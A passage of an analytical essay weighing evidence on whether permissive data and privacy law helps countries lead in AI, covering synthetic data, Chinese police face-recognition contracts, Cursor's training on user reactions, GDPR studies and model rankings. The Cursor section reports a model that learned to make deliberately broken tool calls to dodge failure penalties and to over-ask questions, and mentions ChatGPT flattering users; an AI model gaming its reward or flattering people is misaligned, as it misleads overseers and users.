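All of these methods depend on earlier models trained on broadly collected data. Llama 3 graded the pages for FineWeb-Edu. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the DataComp-LM classifier was trained partly on OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset. Even *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), which aims to get more from a fixed stock of text, used a Qwen model to check its rewritings and 10,000 examples from Google's Gemini to train another checker. A critic can therefore argue that these methods pass on the benefits of broad access without removing the need for it.

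How much knowledge existing models pass on to a new one depends on the method. A grade from 0 to 5 carries at most 2.6 bits of information, so Llama's 460,000 grades amount to about 150 kilobytes. That is far too little to transfer Llama's knowledge of medicine or history, so nearly all the knowledge in a model trained on FineWeb-Edu must come from the pages. The grades can still be hard to replace. Li and colleagues found human judgements of quality to be of limited use for choosing pages. Their classifier improved scores by about four points when its examples of good text were model-written answers and Reddit posts, but not at all when they came from Wikipedia. Some of that gain may be due to the Reddit posts, which people wrote.

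Rewriting can transfer more, because the model may add facts of its own. In one experiment, DatologyAI researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to continue passages from 10 billion tokens of real text. Adding the continuations produced an average score of 46.2%, the same as adding 10 billion tokens of new real text, while repeating the original text produced 45.5%. The continuations seemed to fully replace the new real text, but the researchers acknowledge that Llama, which had already trained on trillions of tokens, may have supplied new knowledge.

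However, a rewriter's ability seems to matter little. In DatologyAI's tests, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest benchmark scores of the four rewriters but produced the best training data. Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 15.3 with a one-billion-parameter Gemma model and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter one. If rewriting worked mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge, the larger model should have produced better training data. But a small model may still have been trained on a lot of data. Meta trained its one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which DatologyAI also tested, on up to nine trillion tokens.

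When a model trains on problems that a program can check, the program doesn't depend on web text, but the model has already learned from it. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that correct marking raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 29.1 points, and random marking raised it by 21.4. Random marks contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement came from bringing out abilities the model already had. Llama and OLMo models gained far less from random marks. Distillation depends most on what an earlier model learned, because the new model trains on that model's answers.

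The objection is strong against the claim that the world could have reached today's models without broad collection of text. It is weaker as a defence of premise 3, which is about competition between countries. A laboratory in Lyon can download the DataComp-LM classifier or an open rewriting model for free, regardless of the law in the country where it was trained. As long as American developers keep publishing such tools, their access to data also benefits their European rivals. The tools also mostly pass on the benefit of public web text, where the main legal risk for American developers is copyright, so they provide little evidence about the value of weak privacy law.

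### What a fair test would need

To find out whether substitutes really replace access, researchers would have to start with a pool of text that a strict law allows. Every classifier, rewriter and teacher would have to learn from that pool alone. A second developer would get the restricted data too, along with the same methods and the same total computing power, since it could filter and rewrite as well. The result could be expressed as the share of the loss recovered:

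(score with substitutes − score without) / (score with full access − score without)

A value of 1 would mean that the substitutes had replaced the data, at least for the abilities tested.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*. They took a fixed set of documents and found pairs on related subjects, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. They trained a model on the same documents, then taught it to write the second document of each pair when given the first. They used it to write billions of tokens of new text and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the real and synthetic text together. No outside model wrote any of the synthetic text. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions.

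| Real text available | Real text repeated | Real text plus self-written text | Far more real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 50 billion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |

The self-written text closed 42% of the gap in the smaller experiment and 48% in the larger one. Automatic checks found factual errors in 15.1% of these synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

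This is good evidence that a developer can make up part of a shortage without borrowing from a stronger model, but it falls short of a fair test in three ways. The documents came from the DataComp-LM collection, so they had already been selected by that collection's filter, which relied on model-written examples. Yang and colleagues matched the number of tokens in the final training run but did not count the compute used to generate the synthetic documents. They also did not apply the new method to the model with more real text, which might have gained from it too.

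The researchers also held back documents at random, so some pages on every common subject remained, whereas opt-outs and privacy rules remove particular subjects. Fan and colleagues' medical experiment would be a better starting point. Researchers could leave out the same nine medical sites, train a rewriter only on the remaining text, have it rewrite the open-access papers in PubMed Central, and test whether training on the results restores the lost points on biomedical questions. None of the experiments described here tried that, and none held back private records, which would be harder to replace because the web contains few documents like them.

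## Where access to private data does raise performance

Evidence on records that never reach the web comes from narrower systems than chatbots, and the best of it is about faces.

### Police contracts and face recognition in China

A company that sells face recognition to a Chinese police force gets access to the force's video. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province hired a firm to build a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The firm could later use such images, or a model trained on them, in a product that tracks shoppers in a store. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether access to police data leads firms to develop more of these commercial products.

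The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make face recognition software and matched them to almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted the firms' products in an official register of new software and major upgrades, then used a text classifier to sort the products by intended customer. The classifier labeled a "visual recognition system for smart retail" as commercial software, for example, and a traffic monitoring system as government software.

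A police contract also brings money, prestige and contacts, so a comparison of firms with and without contracts would not isolate the data. The economists instead compared firms that all had police contracts. For 387 firms, the first one came from a prefecture (a city and its surroundings) with an above-median number of surveillance cameras per resident. For 532 others, it came from a prefecture below the median. The economists called the first kind of contract data-rich and the second data-scarce, and estimated this equation:

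y_it = Σ β1_T × T_it × Data_i + Σ β2_T × T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

Here y_it is the total number of commercial products that firm i had released by half-year t. T_it equals 1 when the firm is T half-years away from its first contract, and Data_i equals 1 if that contract was data-rich. The term α_t controls for anything that affected every firm in half-year t, such as a national subsidy for AI, and γ_i controls for permanent differences between firms. The coefficient β2 measures the change in output after a data-scarce contract, and β1 measures the additional change after a data-rich one. Economists call this a triple-difference design because it compares output before and after a contract, across firms that signed at different times, and between data-rich and data-scarce contracts.

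| Time since first police contract | Commercial products gained after a data-scarce contract | Additional commercial products if data-rich | Additional government products if data-rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

After three years, the 1.9 additional commercial products equaled 20.2% of the commercial products firms had released before their contracts, and the 2.9 additional government products equaled 51.9% of the earlier government products. Firms therefore did not increase their commercial output by cutting their government output. The estimate for commercial products is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9.

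Firms gained about 7.7 commercial products after a data-rich contract and about 5.8 after a data-scarce one, so only a quarter of the gain was specific to data-rich contracts. The rest could reflect the money, the reputation, the firms' own growth or the smaller amount of data that came with any police contract.

### How far the study supports the claim

The comparison is fair only if the two groups of firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Their output did not differ significantly in the two years before the contracts. The result also held when the economists excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections are worth most, and when they excluded contracts from a firm's home province. It held among subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, where a further contract should add little to the firm's reputation. It also held for video software,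 which needs the most data.

Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, questioned an earlier draft's use of cameras per resident to measure data. Suppose Harbin, with 10.6 million people, has 100,000 cameras, and Daqing, with 2.9 million, has 50,000. Daqing would rank higher on this measure, although Harbin has twice the cameras and far more faces to film. The published paper responds that a dense network films the same face many times, which helps training, and that counting total cameras gives the same result.

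Bombardini's other objection is harder to answer. Police forces that rely heavily on cameras may be better at choosing firms with good prospects. A firm that has just hired an excellent research team could win a data-rich contract and then grow quickly, even if the video contributed nothing. Beraja and his co-authors controlled for each firm's age, capital, funding rounds and earlier output, but these controls would not account for the new team.

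One of their checks is weaker than they suggest, because the paper's summary table contradicts part of the argument for it. They compared police contracts with contracts from bodies such as banks and schools, which hold less data, and again found that firms produced more commercial software after the contracts with more data. They argued that differences between the firms that won the contracts were unlikely to explain both results, because those differences often ran in opposite directions. They wrote that police contracts went to better-capitalised firms, but that data-rich police contracts went to less well-capitalised firms than data-scarce ones. The summary table shows the reverse for data-rich contracts, with average capital of $35.3 million against $19.9 million for data-scarce ones. On those figures, better-capitalised firms got the contracts with more data in both comparisons.

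The study has other limits. The economists counted products and did not measure their accuracy, so a firm that sold one program as two would appear more innovative. In tests, their classifier correctly identified a product's intended customer about 72% of the time, although a stricter confidence threshold did not change the study's result. They also inferred each firm's access to data from the number of cameras nearby, without seeing which files the police handed over.

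After a data-rich contract, firms also produced more software for storing and moving data, so some of the benefit may have come from learning to handle large datasets. The estimate barely changed when the economists accounted for how much of this software a firm had made before, which suggests that the data itself mattered. They could not tell whether firms reused the video or only the models trained on it. Requiring firms to delete the video after a contract might therefore have little effect on their later products.

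Even with these doubts, this is the best evidence that private data can raise a country's output of AI products. It supports premise 2 (the data raises capability) more than premise 1 (permissive law supplies the data), because every Chinese firm operated under the same privacy law but only those with contracts received the police video. Beraja and colleagues note that giving data to chosen firms could discourage others from entering the market and slow the whole industry.

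### Where Chinese firms rank

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests accuracy, which the study did not measure. In its one-to-many test, an algorithm searches a database of photographs for a person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the miss rate as the share of searches that fail to return someone who is in the database. A developer could reduce misses by accepting weaker matches, but the algorithm would then wrongly match more people who are not in it. A fair comparison therefore holds the rate of these false alarms constant.

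Chinese firms once dominated these rankings. In August 2020 they took seven of the top ten places in the one-to-one test, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. The Chinese firms SenseTime and CloudWalk later led the one-to-many test, according to Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*. In February 2023 CloudWalk had the best result in four categories and SenseTime in two, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

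Developers from other countries have since reached the top. QazSmartVision, a start-up from Kazakhstan, a country of about 20 million people, led five one-to-many categories in July 2025. Paravision of the United States and Innovatrics of Slovakia were close behind in some of them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company, announced top results in the one-to-many test. That month Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the differences between vendors were shrinking. In September TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose quickly on the same leaderboard (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*).

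The differences were already small in absolute terms. In July 2024, SenseTime missed 0.10% of searches and NEC of Japan missed 0.15% at the same false alarm rate, a difference of five misses per 10,000 searches, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

The success of IDEMIA, a French company, shows that a developer subject to the GDPR can reach the highest accuracy on NIST's tests. IDEMIA may still have trained on government data, since it also sells identity systems to governments and NIST does not publish what developers trained on. Participation is voluntary, so a Chinese firm missing from the top ranks may not have submitted its best algorithm.

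The rankings are also limited because NIST uses mugshots, visa photographs and pictures taken at border posts. Police video would probably help most in recognizing people who walk past a camera without looking at it. Accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and harder to measure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Chinese firms could have an advantage on such images that the rankings wouldn't show.

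### Training on programmers' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published some of the clearest measurements of what customers' behaviour adds to a model. Its Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept or reject each suggestion it shows.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns these reactions into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

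0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training on this reward teaches the model to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. Without records of programmers at work, it would have been hard to teach the model when a suggestion is a distraction.

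Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards, and uses those rewards to update the model. It then runs the new version through a set of coding tests and releases it if it has not become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

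Cursor compared versions by testing them on different groups of users. With live training, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If these changes are relative and users previously kept 80 of every 100 edits, they now keep about 82.

Cursor gives no margins of error. Its reward also depended partly on edits, so the measure of kept edits may be close to what the model was trained to improve. Cursor did not compare live training with the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the users' data. Still, the measurements come from people doing their own work, so they are more relevant to the product than an exam score.

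The gains also added to abilities that the model had learned elsewhere. Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese model that anyone can download, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports. That model could already program, and Cursor used its users' reactions to refine it.

Live training also rewarded unwanted behaviour. Composer calls tools to do things like open a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with a broken tool call. The model could therefore avoid the penalty for failing a difficult task by making a broken call, and it learned to do so deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

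Another flaw was harder to notice. The model lost reward for bad edits but not for failing to write code, so it increasingly asked the user a question when an edit looked risky. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but this reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. Cursor's staff noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when training on users' ratings contributed to ChatGPT flattering people.

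Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of gaming easier to catch, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. This is true when the program visibly fails. But if an edit introduced a security hole that nobody noticed for a year, no one would complain about it within the five-hour cycle, and the edit would count as a success.

### Recording Meta's employees

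In April 2026 Meta told employees about the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents to use computers. An internal announcement said that models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

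An agent could plausibly learn to operate software from recordings of people using it. The web contains many written instructions for filling in an expenses form, but few recordings of someone opening the wrong menu, noticing and going back.

Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme. They feared it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared Meta would use the data to build their replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. A Meta engineer then discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June, in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*, that Meta had suspended the programme.

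Meta has not announced any benefit from the recordings. Business Standard reported in September that the company had not said how it used them or whether it trained any model on them. The programme is therefore evidence that Meta expected such data to be valuable, but not that Meta was right.

### Predicting disease from medical histories

Health records offer a better test, because researchers have published results. In September 2025, Artem Shmatko and colleagues described a model called Delphi-2M in the *Nature* paper *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. It works much like a language model, but instead of words it takes in a person's diagnoses in order, with the age at each one, along with their sex, body weight, smoking and drinking. It predicts which of more than 1,000 diseases the person will develop next, and when.

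The researchers trained Delphi-2M on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, which follows half a million British volunteers. They tested it on pairs of people of the same sex and similar age, one of whom later developed a disease. The score is the probability that the model gave that person the higher risk. Guessing would score 0.5, as would predicting from age and sex alone. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76, so the rest of a person's history helps predict disease.

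The researchers then tested it on 1.9 million people in Danish health registers without retraining it. The average fell to about 0.67, still well above guessing. The drop shows that a model trained on one country's records partly learns how that country diagnoses and records disease. For diabetes, the model predicted less well than a standard blood test, which measures the disease more directly than a history of diagnoses does.

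Delphi-2M has only about two million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical chatbot. The researchers found that this was roughly the best size for the data they had, and that performance improved with more data. At this scale, adding data still improves performance substantially, so a developer with data on twice as many patients would have a real advantage.

They also had the model generate artificial medical histories and trained a second model only on those. The second model performed almost as well as the first. A hospital could therefore share useful training data without sharing its patients' records, although training the model that generates the histories still requires real records.

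### Why private data helps in these cases

Face recognition, code suggestion and disease prediction are narrow tasks, and the private data closely matches each one. Police video shows faces as cameras record them, and a rejected edit shows what a programmer did not want. A medical history is the kind of sequence Delphi-2M has to continue.

The web also has no good replacement for this data. Medical textbooks describe how diabetes leads to kidney disease, but they do not contain the order and timing of 400,000 people's diagnoses, and filtering or rewriting the text could not add them.

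Cursor's data is also hard to replace because its training method needs reactions to the current version of the model. After each update, the old reactions describe the previous model's choices, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions again. A competitor that bought a year of Cursor's records would get less from them than Cursor did. This is the best support for the old argument that users bring data, which then attracts more users. But the advantage comes from having customers, so a law that let every company collect more data would not give a start-up 400 million requests a day.

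### Whether consent or payment could have supplied the data

Cursor can practically get consent to learn from programmers' reactions. It already has an agreement with each user, users benefit from a better model, and a privacy mode lets them keep their code out of training. Paid testers could also judge suggestions, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain note that other developers use paid labelers. But testers do not have to maintain the code afterward, and might accept an edit that its owner would delete. Stricter privacy law could reduce the number of sessions Cursor learns from without ending the method.

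Meta could have paid for recordings of computer use. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the video game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining* (2022). They paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer these inputs from the video alone. That model then labelled 70,000 hours of public Minecraft video, which they used to train another model to play the game. Office software is more varied than Minecraft, so Meta might need more hours, but contractors could work in accounts that contain no real passwords or private messages. Meta has said that participation would be optional if it revived the programme.

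Delphi-2M was trained on data from UK Biobank volunteers, who consented to let researchers follow their medical records. But only about one in twenty of the people invited took part, and those who did were healthier and better off than average. The Danish registers avoid that problem because they cover nearly everyone and Danish law lets approved researchers use them without asking each patient. Denmark does this under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Its advantage comes from decades of public record-keeping and a permit system, which a country cannot get by weakening its privacy law.

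Police video is the hardest case. A city can't ask everyone who walks past a camera for consent, and paying them would be expensive. In 2021 Facebook released videos of 3,011 people whom it had paid to be filmed. At ten dollars a person, filming 30 million people would cost $300 million, excluding the cameras. Developers have other sources, including artificial faces, but these may not be as varied as video of a real street.

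Chinese firms appear to pay for the video indirectly, by charging the police less for their work. Beraja and colleagues found that more firms competed for data-rich contracts and that they bid lower. The police benefit from the lower price, but the people in the video get nothing. A European government could offer the same exchange only if it had a legal basis for sharing the video, so its law on state data would matter more than the rules for private companies.

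Clearview AI better supports the argument that weak privacy law itself gives developers an advantage. It had only photographs scraped from the web and no police camera footage. In 2021 it placed among the ten most accurate of nearly 100 vendors in NIST's one-to-many test. Clearview could not have built such a large collection by asking for consent, and a regulator able to stop the scraping would have denied it much of its data. But companies from France and Kazakhstan have since led the same test, so scraping on Clearview's scale may not be the only way to reach that accuracy.

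## What the record of different legal regimes shows

If permissive data law helps a country lead in AI, countries with more permissive laws should tend to be ahead. A country could lead by inventing more, by building more capable models or by getting new products to its residents sooner. These don't always go together, since a country can get every new chatbot on release day without having built any of them.

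### Patents

Economists often measure invention by counting patents, because patent offices record them by country and year. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, counted 559,962 AI patents at the US patent office from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. They compared EU members with countries whose privacy laws are weaker than the GDPR. They left out six countries whose laws are about as strict, including Japan, South Korea and Israel. In simplified form, they estimated

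ln(patents_it) = α + β1 × After_t + β2 × EU_i + β3 × (After_t × EU_i) + controls + ε_it

where i is the country and t the year. β3 measures how much the gap between the two groups changed after the cut-off year. The estimate was −0.108, which the researchers read as 10.8% fewer AI patents a year in EU countries than the earlier gap would predict. (The exact conversion, e^−0.108 − 1, gives 10.2%.) The controls include economic growth, research spending, population and earlier patents, and the two groups had followed similar trends before the cut-off.

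The cut-off year is 2011, seven years before the GDPR applied and a year before the European Commission formally proposed it. Yoon and his co-authors argue that inventors respond to a law as soon as they expect it. But nobody lost access to data in 2011, so for most of the period the estimate can only reflect expectations. Europe's position also changed for other reasons in those years, including the euro debt crisis and the rise of deep learning, which American companies led. The researchers report that the effect held with cut-offs of 2016 and 2018, but their data end in 2019, less than two years after the law took effect.

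Their results on national culture raise another doubt. The model implies that EU countries with little deference to hierarchy, such as Denmark, gained AI patents relative to similar countries outside the EU, while more deferential ones, such as Romania, lost them. The GDPR binds both countries directly. The researchers believe culture explains the difference, and it may, but so might any other difference between the two countries. They also report that the least "indulgent" EU countries produced 103% fewer patents, which is impossible; the underlying coefficient means about 64% fewer.

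Patents are also a poor measure of progress in language models, because a laboratory can keep its training methods secret or publish them without patenting them. Yoon and his co-authors acknowledge that patent counts may not capture quality, but they got consistent results when they counted AI publications and AI companies instead.

Other patent studies found smaller effects or none. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) sorted AI patents from 57 countries by how much data their methods need. Deep learning counted as data-intensive, while hand-written rules and training on synthetic data counted as data-saving. After the GDPR, applicants more exposed to the EU market moved towards data-saving methods. Martin and von Grafenstein's critical review, *Innovation and the GDPR* (February 2026), puts the changes among EU firms at 1.6% more data-saving patents, 1.5% fewer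 data-intensive ones and 1.1% fewer AI patents overall.

| Study | Comparison | Change in patents |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | EU members and countries with weaker privacy law | 10.8% fewer AI patents |
| Frey and colleagues | Applicants with more and less exposure to the EU | 1.1% fewer AI patents among EU firms |
| Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance* | Non-EU firms in industries selling more and less to EU consumers | No significant change in total patents |
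| Rydfors (2025), in *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* | Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel | No significant change in AI patents |

The two null results are weak evidence that the GDPR had no effect. Frey and Presidente left EU firms out of their main analysis. Rydfors's bachelor's thesis covered only five countries, including Israel, which Yoon and his co-authors excluded because its privacy law is so similar to Europe's. The GDPR probably did reduce AI patenting in Europe somewhat, but the estimates differ tenfold, and the smaller one comes from a comparison based on the date the law took effect.

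### How compliance slows firms that still have the data

Suppose a firm in Milan wants to train a model on its customers' emails. It has to choose a legal ground, write down the purpose, assess the risks and build a way to find and delete one person's messages on request. It may end up with the same emails as a competitor in Texas, but months later and after its engineers have spent time on paperwork. Much of this work costs about the same for ten thousand customers as for ten million, so it is a bigger burden for small firms. Investors may also wait if they can't tell whether the product is lawful. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, attributes some of the difficulty of developing AI in Europe to such legal uncertainty.

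Online tracking in Europe shows that a privacy law can raise compliance costs without a lasting loss of data. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, European websites used about 15% fewer tracking and similar tools just after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, but use had largely recovered by the end of the year. They think this is partly because regulators tolerated consent banners that pushed people to agree. The compliance work lasted longer. Six years after the law took effect, nearly 80% of German companies in one survey had still not fully implemented it.

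Frey and Presidente tried to separate the two effects using the accounts of 276,638 firms outside the EU. They measured each industry's exposure by the share of its consumer sales that went to the EU in 2010. Profits at more exposed technology firms fell by 2.1% after 2018, while sales did not change. Losing data needed for advertising should have reduced sales too, so the economists attributed the fall in profits to costs. The effect faded after about a year, and they do not claim that the GDPR caused it. An earlier version, *The GDPR effect*, reported an 8% fall in profits and a 2% fall in sales across the full sample, which shows how much the estimate depends on the method. *GDPR* (2025), by the French privacy regulator CNIL, wrongly presents the 2.1% as a loss for technology firms in the EU.

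*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how firms use data. It uses a global cloud provider's monthly records of how much data firms stored and how much computing they bought from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than they would have if their use had grown in step with that of similar American firms. Their cloud use was still growing, but more slowly.

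The economists then estimated that data would have to become 22% more expensive to produce this change. An earlier version gave 20%, the figure Draghi used. The effect on firms' total costs was far smaller, between 0.1% and 0.6%, because firms spend much more on computing than on storing data, and even more on wages and equipment. Larger firms faced a smaller increase in the cost of data.

Martin and von Grafenstein reject the 20% figure in the earlier version. They object that its method, which is much the same in the revised paper, assumes the GDPR makes storing data more expensive than computing with it, although the law regulates both. They also find it implausible that manufacturers cut their storage most, since software firms handle more personal data. They suspect that the American AI boom, which began to accelerate in 2018, made the two groups diverge. But AI uses a great deal of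 computing, so a boom should have widened the computing gap more than the storage gap, and the opposite happened. The slower growth in Europe is fairly well established, but it is unclear how much of it the GDPR caused. The study covered ordinary businesses and excluded multinationals, so it provides little evidence about how many tokens an AI laboratory can train on.

Surveys also suggest that the GDPR hinders the use of AI, but they don't establish how much. In 2024, 52% of German companies told the industry association Bitkom that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, while 24% of firms in a survey by the research institute ZEW said it hindered or prevented their use of AI. An analysis of ZEW's data up to 2020 found no drop in total innovation, but firms earned 0.9% less from wholly new products and 1.8% more from improvements.

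A few firms may have benefited from the law. Among 11 large American financial companies, those with more business in Europe later invested more in AI, perhaps because the law had forced them to organise their data. Martin and von Grafenstein, who describe all these results, doubt that this finding applies to an average European company. A privacy law can also strengthen the companies that already have the most data. In a study they describe of California's privacy law, voice-assistant makers that held a lot of their own customer data pulled ahead of other makers after the law.

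### When products reach Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, is the most complete record of late releases. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

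The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 must count a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially rules on training with personal data, and it held up image, audio and video features more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and regulators could not yet enforce them.

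The researchers call these attributions tentative because they rely on public sources. A company lobbying against the GDPR has a reason to blame it for a late launch, and few companies like to admit that a product wasn't ready. But the regulator's statements confirm the cause of Meta's pause in 2024.

Most of the delays did not keep people from the best available model. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on the model from the first day.

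Britain and the EU have similar privacy laws, so the law's wording can't easily explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower answers about how the rules apply to language models. Meta paused for three months in Britain and eleven in the EU, which fits this explanation. The EU's 24 official languages could also have delayed some launches. But the EU is a much larger market, so companies had more to lose by waiting there.

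Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market. The GDPR's text did not change in that period. Regulators had clarified what they expected, and the companies had larger legal teams and more reason to sell everywhere. This suggests that much of the earlier delay came from uncertainty, which a government can reduce without weakening people's rights. GovAI now considers American national security policy a potentially greater barrier. It reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable model and a version of its Mythos model available only to selected organisations.

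Late releases mostly affect European users and the companies that build on American models. They are not evidence that European developers train worse models. A delay could even give a European competitor time without its strongest rival.

### Where the leading models come from

American companies make the most capable models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 December 2026, with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337.

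Raschka, an AI researcher, measures such gaps by how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score 93 days before Kimi did. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models. China therefore leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months and trails American closed models by about three months. None of the flagship open-weight releases Raschka names is European.

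How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with published questions but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because published questions end up in training data, which raises scores without making the model much more capable. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, ahead of leading models from OpenAI and Google at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

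All these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with the United States. Chinese companies also have closed models, and American laboratories have stronger unreleased models. Still, a lag of three to ten months is too small to suggest that either country's data law gives its developers a decisive advantage.

The ranking also fits the theory badly in several places. Chinese privacy law does not recognise legitimate interest, the ground that Meta relied on in Europe, though Chinese developers may owe part of their progress to distillation from American models. Japan has had one of the world's most permissive copyright rules since 2019, but no Japanese model is among these leaders. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is based in London, under a privacy law that closely resembles the GDPR, but it has belonged to Google since 2014 and uses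 Google's money and chips.

### Chips, money and people

Computing power is the strongest rival explanation for the American lead over China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot needed that capacity to run the model for customers, but companies can often use the same chips for training.

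The scaling law gives a sense of how much computing matters compared with small losses of data. Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. With ten times the computing power, the developer could train a model ten times larger on the same text. Using the 2022 constants, this would lower the loss by

406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 − 406.4 / (7 × 10^11)^0.34 ≈ 0.045

Losing 8% of the tokens would raise it by 0.002, so the extra computing power has more than 20 times the effect. The calculation is rough, but a country with far fewer chips would struggle to make up for the shortage with slightly more permissive rules on web text.

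Capital differs by a similar factor. Stanford University's *AI Index* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. These figures exclude Chinese state funding, so the real gap with China is smaller.

Researchers move between countries more easily than chips do. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% earned their first degree in China, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. The United States therefore draws much of its talent from other countries, including China, its main rival.

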